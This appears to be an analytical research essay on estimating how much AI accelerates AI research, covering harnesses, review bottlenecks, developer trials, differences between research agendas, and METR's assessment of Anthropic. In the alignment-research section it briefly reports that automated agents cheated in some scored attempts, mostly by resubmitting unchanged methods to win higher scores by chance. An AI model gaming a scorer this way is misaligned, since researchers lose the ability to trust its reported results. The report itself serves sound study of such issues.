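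The most careful comparison is *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. Switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hardest tasks, about as many as rerunning the same harness did. No harness was best for every model. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 percentage points on one model and led one of them by 14 points on another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models on 642 coding tasks and found that the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

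Cost varies much more between harnesses than success rate does. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest on some models, but three to four times as much on another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task. A lab with a fixed inference compute budget gets a quarter as much AI labour from a harness that uses four times as much compute per task. If AI did all the research and the parallelisation exponent were 0.4, that would slow algorithmic progress by about a quarter.

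Coding benchmarks are a limited guide to research, though. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested seven models on 36 longer tasks, such as improving a training method or speeding up code for AI chips. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code were more consistent in their makers' own harnesses than in a shared one, but their best results hardly changed. Giving models a record of experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.02, because old conclusions can mislead as well as help. A lab that gives a model access to its past experiments may therefore gain less than it expects.

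### Access, permission and review

Benchmarks give every agent the files and tools for the job, so they can't measure the effect of denying a model access to the systems it needs. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some background text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. At a lab that kept AI away from live training jobs, a person would have had to run each test for Claude.

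Permission to launch experiments matters in the same way. Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes to prepare an experiment, which then runs for 50 minutes. If the agent can launch experiments itself, it completes 24 a day. If a person has to approve each one and takes an hour on average to reply, it completes 12. Other agents can use the chips in the meantime, so the lab doesn't waste compute, but each line of research takes twice as long.

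Human review also limits the speed-up. Anthropic says its staff now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much the whole can speed up. Suppose a change to the code used to take eight hours to write and one to review, and AI cuts the writing to one hour. The total falls from nine hours to two, a speed-up of 4.5. If the AI's code is longer and takes two hours to review, the speed-up is only 3. If an automated reviewer cuts review to half an hour, the speed-up is 6. Even if writing took no time, an hour of review would limit the speed-up to 9.

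Anthropic has introduced a reviewer of this kind, a version of Claude that reads every proposed code change. Anthropic estimates that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Because it would have missed the rest, a lab that dropped human review might lose some of the saved time to faulty code and spoiled experiments. A more cautious lab may choose to keep human review and accept a lower multiplier.

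*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) argues that frictions like these make it unclear how much benchmark gains raise productivity. It suggests that companies track what their AI systems are allowed to do and how researchers spend their time. It also notes that nobody knows whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams.

### Who is using it

METR's early-2025 trial is the best-known evidence that a capable model does not always speed up capable people. METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had sped them up. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI tools.

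That result is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and this time AI cut their time on a task by an estimated 18%. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%. The confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new recruits, so both include no effect.

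The true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting problems that would take AI 2 hours and a person 20. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR decided that the design was no longer reliable, though it thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than they had a year before.

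The returning developers' larger gain may not be a benefit of experience, because the intervals overlap and the new recruits worked on a wider range of projects. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

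Larger differences appear even within one organisation. METR (2026) used Claude Code session records from January 2026 to estimate the time savings of seven of its technical staff. On tasks done with the tool, the estimates ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, and people who ran more agents at once may have saved more. These are soft upper limits on the true uplift, because the staff would not have done all those tasks by hand. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, people who used AI more and had more experience with it reported greater gains, as did people at start-ups. But people for whom AI works well may use it more, so the survey doesn't show that practice causes the gains.

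### Do labs converge?

No public study appears to compare one model's effect at two or more frontier labs. METR would like to see its survey repeated inside the major AI companies with the same questions. That would be a start, but a clean comparison would still be difficult because labs rely on their own models. For example, Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview before its release, when no other lab could have used it.

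One objection is that differences in integration won't last. If one lab finds a better way to use a model, others will hear about it, hire people who know how it works, and do the same. The model would then have much the same multiplier everywhere, at least among labs with similar staff and chips. The objection seems largely right for harnesses. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are available to anyone, and strong models already do about equally well in different harnesses.

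Other practices are harder to copy. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some of that information may concern algorithms rather than ways of working, but Anthropic evidently believes its rivals don't know everything that makes it fast.

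The bottleneck also changes over time. Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, review became the bottleneck, and the company now also has more project ideas than it can pursue. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill. A rival can copy the automated reviewer, but by then the first lab may be working on a different bottleneck. Some differences are also deliberate. A lab may keep AI away from its training cluster for safety reasons even though it knows that others allow it.

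A multiplier describes the pace of research at a particular time, so a lab that is even slightly slower to learn how to use a model will have a lower one in the meantime. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 5.8 to 8 times its old level between the first and second quarters of 2026. If that rise came entirely from people learning to use the same model better, a lab one quarter behind would have had a researcher uplift of about 2.4 instead of 2.8. It could eventually close that gap by copying the other lab's methods, but copying would not close the gap between a lab that spends 30% of its time on code and a lab that spends 70%.

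## Why does the multiplier depend on what is being researched?

AI speeds up some kinds of research much more than others, even within one lab, because they differ in how much compute an experiment needs, how easily researchers can check the result, and how much of the work depends on judgement rather than execution. A team trying to make a model run faster can test an idea in minutes and measure directly whether it worked. A team designing a new architecture (the basic structure of a neural network) may have to wait weeks for a large training run. A team studying whether future models might deceive their developers could spend months deciding what to measure.

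### How much compute an experiment needs

The informal poll behind Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 25 gives a rough idea of how much the need for compute matters. With a tenth of the compute, the median AI safety researcher expected to work at 60% of current speed, while Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 40% for frontier labs.

Suppose AI makes the staff on both agendas work 30 times faster, which leaves a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. If a tenfold cut in compute reduces speed to a fraction $p$, and every further tenfold cut does the same, the overall speed-up is

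$$30 \times p^{\log_{10} 30} \approx 30 \times p^{1.48}$$

This gives a multiplier of about 14 for the safety researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland give 7 for frontier researchers, though the formula in their footnote comes to nearly 8. So the same AI would speed up the safety researchers' work about twice as much.

The individual answers are further apart. One respondent said that cutting compute to a tenth would halve the speed of empirical research but wouldn't slow theoretical research at all.

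| Kind of work | Speed with a tenth of the compute | Speed-up if staff work 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| One respondent's theoretical research | 1 | 30 |
| Median answer of the safety researchers | 0.6 | 14 |
| The same respondent's empirical research | 0.5 | 11 |
| Frontier research (a guess) | 0.4 | 7 to 8 |
| Lowest answer in the poll | 0.2 | 2.8 |

These numbers illustrate the effect, but the evidence behind them is far too weak to use them as multipliers for real agendas. The median is based on six answers, which seem to come from only five people, because Kokotajlo and Lifland counted both figures from the respondent who gave two. Nobody in the poll considered a thirtyfold cut. The formula also assumes that each successive cut hurts equally, but the same group thought that ten times more compute would help them only slightly. If compute matters more as it gets scarcer, a thirtyfold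 cut would hurt more than the formula implies, and the speed-ups in the table are too high.

A larger Twitter poll with 185 responses supports the idea that compute needs vary. Its median respondent expected ten times the compute to make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast, probably nearer 2, while the safety researchers' median was 1.18.

### How easily a result can be checked

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models cheaper to run or getting better performance out of a finished model. They expect less help with new architectures, which take a lot of resources to test.

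Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, provides the clearest example of what is possible when results are easy to check. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared survey of the literature and proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the result and disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could see each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

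The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also improved behaviour on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

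These results don't establish a progress multiplier. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is most of what researchers normally do. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues give both reasons for not considering this a direct comparison.

Another of their results helps explain why the agenda matters. They started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. Both sets of agents had read the same survey of human research, so this doesn't mean that human ideas are worthless. But when an attempt takes half an hour on one chip, a lab can try many directions without needing to know in advance which is best.

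That stops working when attempts are slow. If five agents share 150 attempts equally, each makes 30 in a row. If each attempt took three days because the bad behaviour appeared only after a model had worked that long, the search would take three months instead of two days. More agents could run more attempts at once, but they would learn less from one attempt before starting the next. Chen and colleagues expect that harder alignment problems will often require such slow attempts, and they worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

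Even when research is easy to score, agents can raise the score without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### How much depends on judgement

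Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into selecting experiments and implementing them. Research agendas also differ in which of the two limits their progress. Some teams know what to build and need it built quickly, while others could build almost anything in a week but don't know what is worth building.

Their survey of OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff suggests that selection accounts for more of the difference between researchers than implementation does. Replacing median researchers with top ones gives a 6.25-fold gain, or 3.25-fold if the top researchers are better only at selection. If the gains from the two skills multiply, implementation accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9.

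AI can also speed up research by choosing better experiments, even when it can't implement them any faster. Suppose researchers spend half their time implementing experiments and AI doesn't speed that up. By Amdahl's law, the research could go at most twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this limit doesn't apply if AI picks better experiments. If each experiment were five times as informative, research would go five times as fast, even if each experiment took just as long. So on an agenda that relies on judgement, the multiplier could be very high or close to 1, depending on how good the model's judgement is.

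*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good AI safety proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

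The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and all the other models scored within that range. At its lowest reasoning setting, Fable 5 scored only 48%.

Some of the models' errors came from a bias that developers might be able to fix. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, though only 18 pairs were suitable for that comparison.

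The human standard is also weaker than the 77% figure suggests. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They had about six minutes to score each proposal and another four to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A lab might therefore lose little by letting a model decide the close cases, where experts disagree anyway.

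For the clearer cases, how much poor judgement matters depends on how much compute each experiment needs. Suppose one proposal in each pair is worth pursuing, the other is worthless, and the experts' labels are correct. Someone who chooses correctly 77% of the time gets 77 good projects out of 100. A model that chooses correctly 60% of the time would need to run about 128 projects to get as many. The extra 28 would take only 14 hours of training on one chip on Chen and colleagues' agenda, but they would be a serious loss if each project needed a thousand chips for a month.

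Models do better on other tests of judgement. *TasteVal* (2026) gives models fixed problems and scores the outcomes of the experiments they design, and the best model beats the expert baseline. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

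*IdeaTaste* (2026) found almost the reverse. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. A proposal can be good without matching anything people did, but expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to those that matched no human paper.

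These results may conflict because the fields and tests are so different, or because designing an experiment is easier when the problem is fixed and has a score. Either way, we can't expect a model to show the same level of research judgement on every agenda.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The agenda also affects what kind of progress faster research produces. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. A lab's models could therefore keep getting better at optimising code, and speed up the next round of optimisation, without improving nearly as fast at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would probably cover everything that is easy to check, including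 much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually spread to the rest.

The multiplier depends on which capability someone measures. Suppose AI triples a lab's pace of improvement on tasks with clear answers and raises it by 20% on everything else. The multiplier is then 3 when measured on tasks with clear answers and 1.2 when measured on other tasks.

Evidence about real labs comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before applies to well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far this finding extends to more complex work, and that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. A test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, described by Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real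 work?*, suggests a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. However, the test measures the level of broad capability, and a model can fall short of a standard while improving quickly.

A similar imbalance can arise within algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. Suppose the two use equal amounts of compute, and AI speeds up progress on one of them tenfold. At first, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast, the average of 10 and 1. Once that process has become ten times as efficient relative to the other, it uses only one eleventh of the total compute, so improving it further saves little. By then the multiplier has fallen to 1.8, even though AI still speeds up progress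 on that process tenfold.

Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Hard limits can also end a growth spurt. For example, if the code that runs a model on its chips already achieves half of the chips' maximum efficiency, AI help can at most double that efficiency.

### Averaging over agendas

A multiplier for a whole lab combines research agendas with very different speed-ups, so it depends on how much weight each agenda gets. The lab may change those weights because of AI.

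Suppose a lab divides its effort equally between making models cheaper to run, where AI speeds up research 8 times, and designing architectures, where it speeds up research 1.5 times. Each agenda has diminishing returns, so putting four times the effort into it doubles its output. The lab could have any of these multipliers:

| How the two kinds of output combine | Effort stays equally divided | Lab divides effort in the best way |
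|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other | 4.75 | 5.8 |
| The lab needs equal amounts of both | 1.5 | 2.1 |

If either kind of output will do, the lab should move 97% of its effort to making models cheaper to run, where AI helps most. If it needs both equally, it should put 97% into architectures, which have become the bottleneck. Either move raises the multiplier, so a calculation based on a fixed list of tasks underestimates what a lab can gain.

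Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on this freedom in their forecasts. They expect a lab with plentiful AI labour to do more of the research that needs little compute, such as building elaborate software around existing models. frmsaul (2026) similarly argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that if AI takes over the safety research problems that have a number to improve, people will have more time for the work that AI does badly, such as deciding which numbers matter and interpreting surprising results.

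The gain is harder to measure once AI has changed what a lab works on. If the lab in the example shifts 97% of its effort to making models cheaper to run, an average weighted by current effort gives a multiplier of 7.8 instead of 5.8. This is too high because the lab wouldn't have put so much effort there without AI. If the lab shifts its effort to architectures instead, the same method gives 1.7, which is too low. An accurate figure requires knowing what the lab would have worked on without AI and how much each kind of result is worth.

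A lab may also move towards work that the multiplier doesn't measure. Kokotajlo and Lifland list theory, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among the areas that AI could speed up without costly experiments. Some of that work leads to better algorithms, but much of it has other aims. If AI made interpretability much faster, a lab might respond by moving half its researchers there from algorithms. It might then learn a great deal about its models but end up with a lower progress multiplier.

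## Faster than what, and how much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Nobody can observe how fast a lab would be moving today without AI, so people often compare this year's progress with an earlier year's. That can give a very different answer, because between those years a lab also hires people, buys chips and finds new lines of research, while the easiest ideas run out.

The two comparisons fit together like this:

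$$Y = M \times N$$

$Y$ is how many times faster progress is now than in the earlier year. $M$ is how many times faster it is now than it would be without AI. $N$, the effect of everything else, is how many times faster progress would be now without AI than it was in the earlier year. Suppose a lab's models improve twice as fast as they did last year. If hiring and new ideas would have made progress 1.25 times as fast anyway, AI accounts for a factor of 1.6. If progress without AI would have slowed to 0.8 of last year's pace, because ideas had become harder to find, AI accounts for a factor of 2.5.

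The rate of progress can nearly double from one period to the next with little help from AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, and Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than over the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that these models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Researchers were getting little help from AI then. Even for March 2025, the technical workers METR surveyed estimated that AI made their work only 1.3 times as valuable, and METR suspects that was too high. So in 2024 $Y$ was about 1.9 while $M$ was probably close to 1.

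### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the main public evidence about how fast one lab is accelerating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not try the unreleased models.

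Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

Other sources soon gave the figure different baselines. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and Cotra compared the new pace with that of the previous twelve months. METR's baseline is 19 months long and falls almost entirely after the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024, so Anthropic has doubled a pace that was probably already fast. If Anthropic had followed the industry's trend until then, its pace in October 2026, with the same models and staff, would be about 3.6 times its pace in 2022–2024 rather than twice.

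The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The scores alone are therefore compatible with anything from a slight acceleration at the lab to an almost threefold one.

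When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warns that an unusually slow stretch before late 2025 could exaggerate the later increase. An error in the old pace affects the estimate as much as an error in the new one. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the current trend at about 29 points a year. That is a 1.9-fold acceleration if the old pace was 15 points a year, and a 1.4-fold one if it was 21.

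METR's judgement also rests on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic redacted details of bottlenecks and internal measures, including estimates of algorithmic progress, which would come closest to a progress multiplier. Publishing this evidence might not settle the matter, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion about it. A lab that moved chips from safety to capabilities would speed up its models' progress without help from AI, so the check could have helped measure $N$.

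### From a share to a multiplier

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, with one calling it the main cause and the other ranking it in the top two. A third favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. But hiring can explain an acceleration only if the staff began growing faster, because the old pace already reflects steady growth.

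The share of an acceleration due to AI can be converted into a multiplier. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, the pace without AI would be 1.18. Overall progress is then 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast as it would be without AI. If algorithms accounted for two thirds of progress in the baseline period, the same figures imply a progress multiplier of about 1.85.

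The choice of baseline also explains an apparent contradiction. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Three months later, news outlets ran headlines saying that the company's progress had doubled. These claims can both be true, because progress can be 1.9 times as fast as in an earlier period but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI.

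The margin was small, though. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's August report had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic still considered a figure above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

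### Does compute bought because of AI count?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a lab can also give its researchers more chips for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration when those chips are counted separately.

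His calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to $L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labour and $E$ is experiment compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, so an extra chip becomes more valuable. The lab should keep adding chips until the last one is worth only what it costs. If $v$ is the value of a unit of progress and $c$ is the cost of a chip, that happens when

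$$0.45\,v\left(\frac{L}{E}\right)^{0.55} = c$$

As long as $v$ and $c$ stay the same, $L/E$ must stay the same. If AI makes researchers $K$ times as productive, the lab should therefore use $K$ times as much experiment compute. Algorithms then improve $K$ times as fast, since $K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the speed-up and compute 45%.

The rest of the argument appears in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model. Tadepalli applies the 55:45 split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with the other 20% explained by neither.

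Suppose Anthropic's algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before, and ignore the unexplained part. On Tadepalli's account, AI has made researchers 2.5 times as productive, and the lab has given them 2.5 times as much compute as it otherwise would have. The first change alone would make progress 1.66 times as fast, and the second 1.51 times. Without the extra compute, researchers would have to be 5.3 times as productive to produce the same speed-up. Tadepalli's argument therefore lowers both the estimate of how much AI helps each researcher and the share of the speed-up attributed to AI.

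Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic lost its AI tomorrow but kept its chips, its algorithms would improve 1.51 times as fast as before instead of 2.5 times, so by this test AI contributes a factor of 1.66. If AI had never been able to help with research, Anthropic wouldn't have wanted the extra chips, so by this second test AI contributes the whole 2.5. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have used the second test. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of the progress multiplier requires the first, because it holds compute fixed. The first is also more useful to a government that wants to know whether limiting research chips would slow AI development, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours such limits.

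The rest of the dispute is about facts. Tadepalli calculates what a lab ought to do with its chips, not what Anthropic did. He acknowledges that extra chips may get more expensive, since the lab must either buy them or take them from training runs and customers. If the cost of another chip rises in proportion to $E^{\gamma}$, AI's part of the joint effect becomes

$$\frac{0.55 + \gamma}{1 + \gamma}$$

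For AI to account for 80% of the speed-up, $\gamma$ would have to be 1.25, meaning the cost of an extra chip rises about 2.4-fold each time the lab doubles its experiment compute. (Barlark gives Tadepalli's own figure as about 2.5.) If labour and compute are harder to substitute than the formula assumes, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost of an extra chip quadruples with each doubling.

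Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI's part would reach 80% if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment, and finds this hard to believe of a lab that must think about its compute all the time. The case is not so extreme in the example, though, where researchers would be 3.8 times as productive and experiment compute would be 1.5 times its normal level, instead of 2.5 times for both. To tell which case is right, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic's experiment compute grew beyond its usual trend. On this subject, METR apparently published only a forecast that a shortage of experiment compute was unlikely to hold Anthropic back much over the next year. Tadepalli replies that one would expect this if the company can keep adding chips.

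Interviews partly support his argument. One researcher told METR that staff were "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code, and extra chips help most in that situation. But a lab may also get more chips for reasons unrelated to faster researchers. Todd notes that revenue pays for compute and that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Chips that Anthropic would have given its researchers anyway belong in $N$, whichever test one uses.

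### Why the same uplift achieves less over time

Before AI helped much, labs needed more staff and compute every year to keep progress steady, because ideas were getting harder to find. A lab that doubles its pace uses up ideas twice as fast, but its human workforce still grows at roughly the old rate. Cotra argues that AI therefore has to help more and more to sustain the same acceleration. She estimates that a 4- to 9-fold labour uplift would double the overall pace of progress at first, but that keeping it doubled would take about a 10-fold uplift after several months.

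A simpler example involves only algorithms. Suppose a lab needs 50% more research effort each year to keep its algorithms improving at a steady pace, and hiring and new chips provide it. AI then makes labour four times as productive, which doubles the pace if the labour exponent is 0.5. Over the next year the lab covers two years' worth of ground, so by the end it needs 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as much effort to keep up the doubled pace. Hiring and chips provide a factor of 1.5, and AI has to provide the other 1.5. Because of the exponent, AI's effect on labour productivity has to grow by a factor of 2.25, from 4 times to 9 times.

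| Time since AI doubled the pace | Uplift needed to keep the pace doubled | Progress multiplier with that uplift | Pace if uplift stays at 4 (old pace = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 20 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The last column describes a lab that keeps using an unchanged model. Its progress multiplier stays at 2, because the problems would get harder for a lab without AI too. But its pace relative to the pace before AI falls from 2 to 1.3. At a lab whose AI improves just enough to keep the pace doubled, that ratio stays at 2 while the multiplier rises to 4.5. After two years, anyone who mistook the ratio for the multiplier would underestimate the multiplier at both labs.

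How quickly the figures diverge depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, which nobody knows well. If steady progress required only 20% more effort each year, the uplift needed after one year would be 5.8 instead of 9. Extra experiment compute of the kind Tadepalli describes would reduce the needed uplift further. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

### The baseline without AI is disappearing

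The comparison that defines the multiplier requires someone to work without AI, and fewer people are willing to do so. Such refusals were the main reason Becker and colleagues abandoned the design of METR's second developer trial.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using an older model as the baseline. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

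That figure is Fable 5's speed-up relative to Opus 4.6. To get its speed-up over working without AI, one would have to multiply the figure by Opus 4.6's own speed-up on the same task. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 made them 3 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them 5.4 times as fast. Opus 4.6's own speed-up is missing, and measuring it requires people to work without AI. Some results may also be out of reach for an unaided person in any reasonable time, in which case no finite speed-up describes the difference.

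A moving baseline can hide progress, too. If people worked 1.8 times as fast with each new model as with the one before, every comparison of successive models would give 1.8, but the total gain after three models would be almost sixfold. The pilot also counted only time when a person was actively working. A lab's pace depends on calendar time, which includes time spent waiting for agents and experiments.

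Even volunteers who agree to work without AI become a less suitable baseline over time, because someone who started work in 2026 may never have done the job without it. The staff in Kokotajlo and Lifland's unaided lab are used to working without AI. Using people who have just lost familiar tools in their place would make the baseline too slow and the multiplier too high.

### Which model deserves the credit?

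The progress seen in a new model comes from research done with earlier ones. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its capability scores were far above those of earlier Claude models. One analysis of the jump is titled *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic's staff also reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. That gain can't explain much of the jump, because most of the research behind Mythos Preview must have happened before anyone could use it. If AI contributed to the jump, the contribution came mainly from older models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

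AI may not have contributed much to the speed-up. Todd considers four explanations for it: a fluke or a period of catching up, more training compute, better skills at working as an agent, and AI's help to researchers. Only the last implies a higher progress multiplier.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* guesses that training Mythos Preview took about $10^{27}$ calculations, roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend. But the run may have been unusually large for Anthropic, since leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new tier above Opus. In that case the jump might be temporary, and later models would return to a slower pace, though perhaps still a faster one than before. The analysis adds that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

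Later models help to distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards. The unreleased models that METR included don't fit that pattern, and the latest data raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

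A jump and a lasting acceleration could both have happened. When dprkay fitted METR's published scores with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper trend, the new trend was 1.63 times as steep as the old one. Some of the difference between 1.63 and 1.9 may therefore come from a bigger model rather than faster research. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against this, although dprkay thinks the finding might apply to the trend but not the jump.

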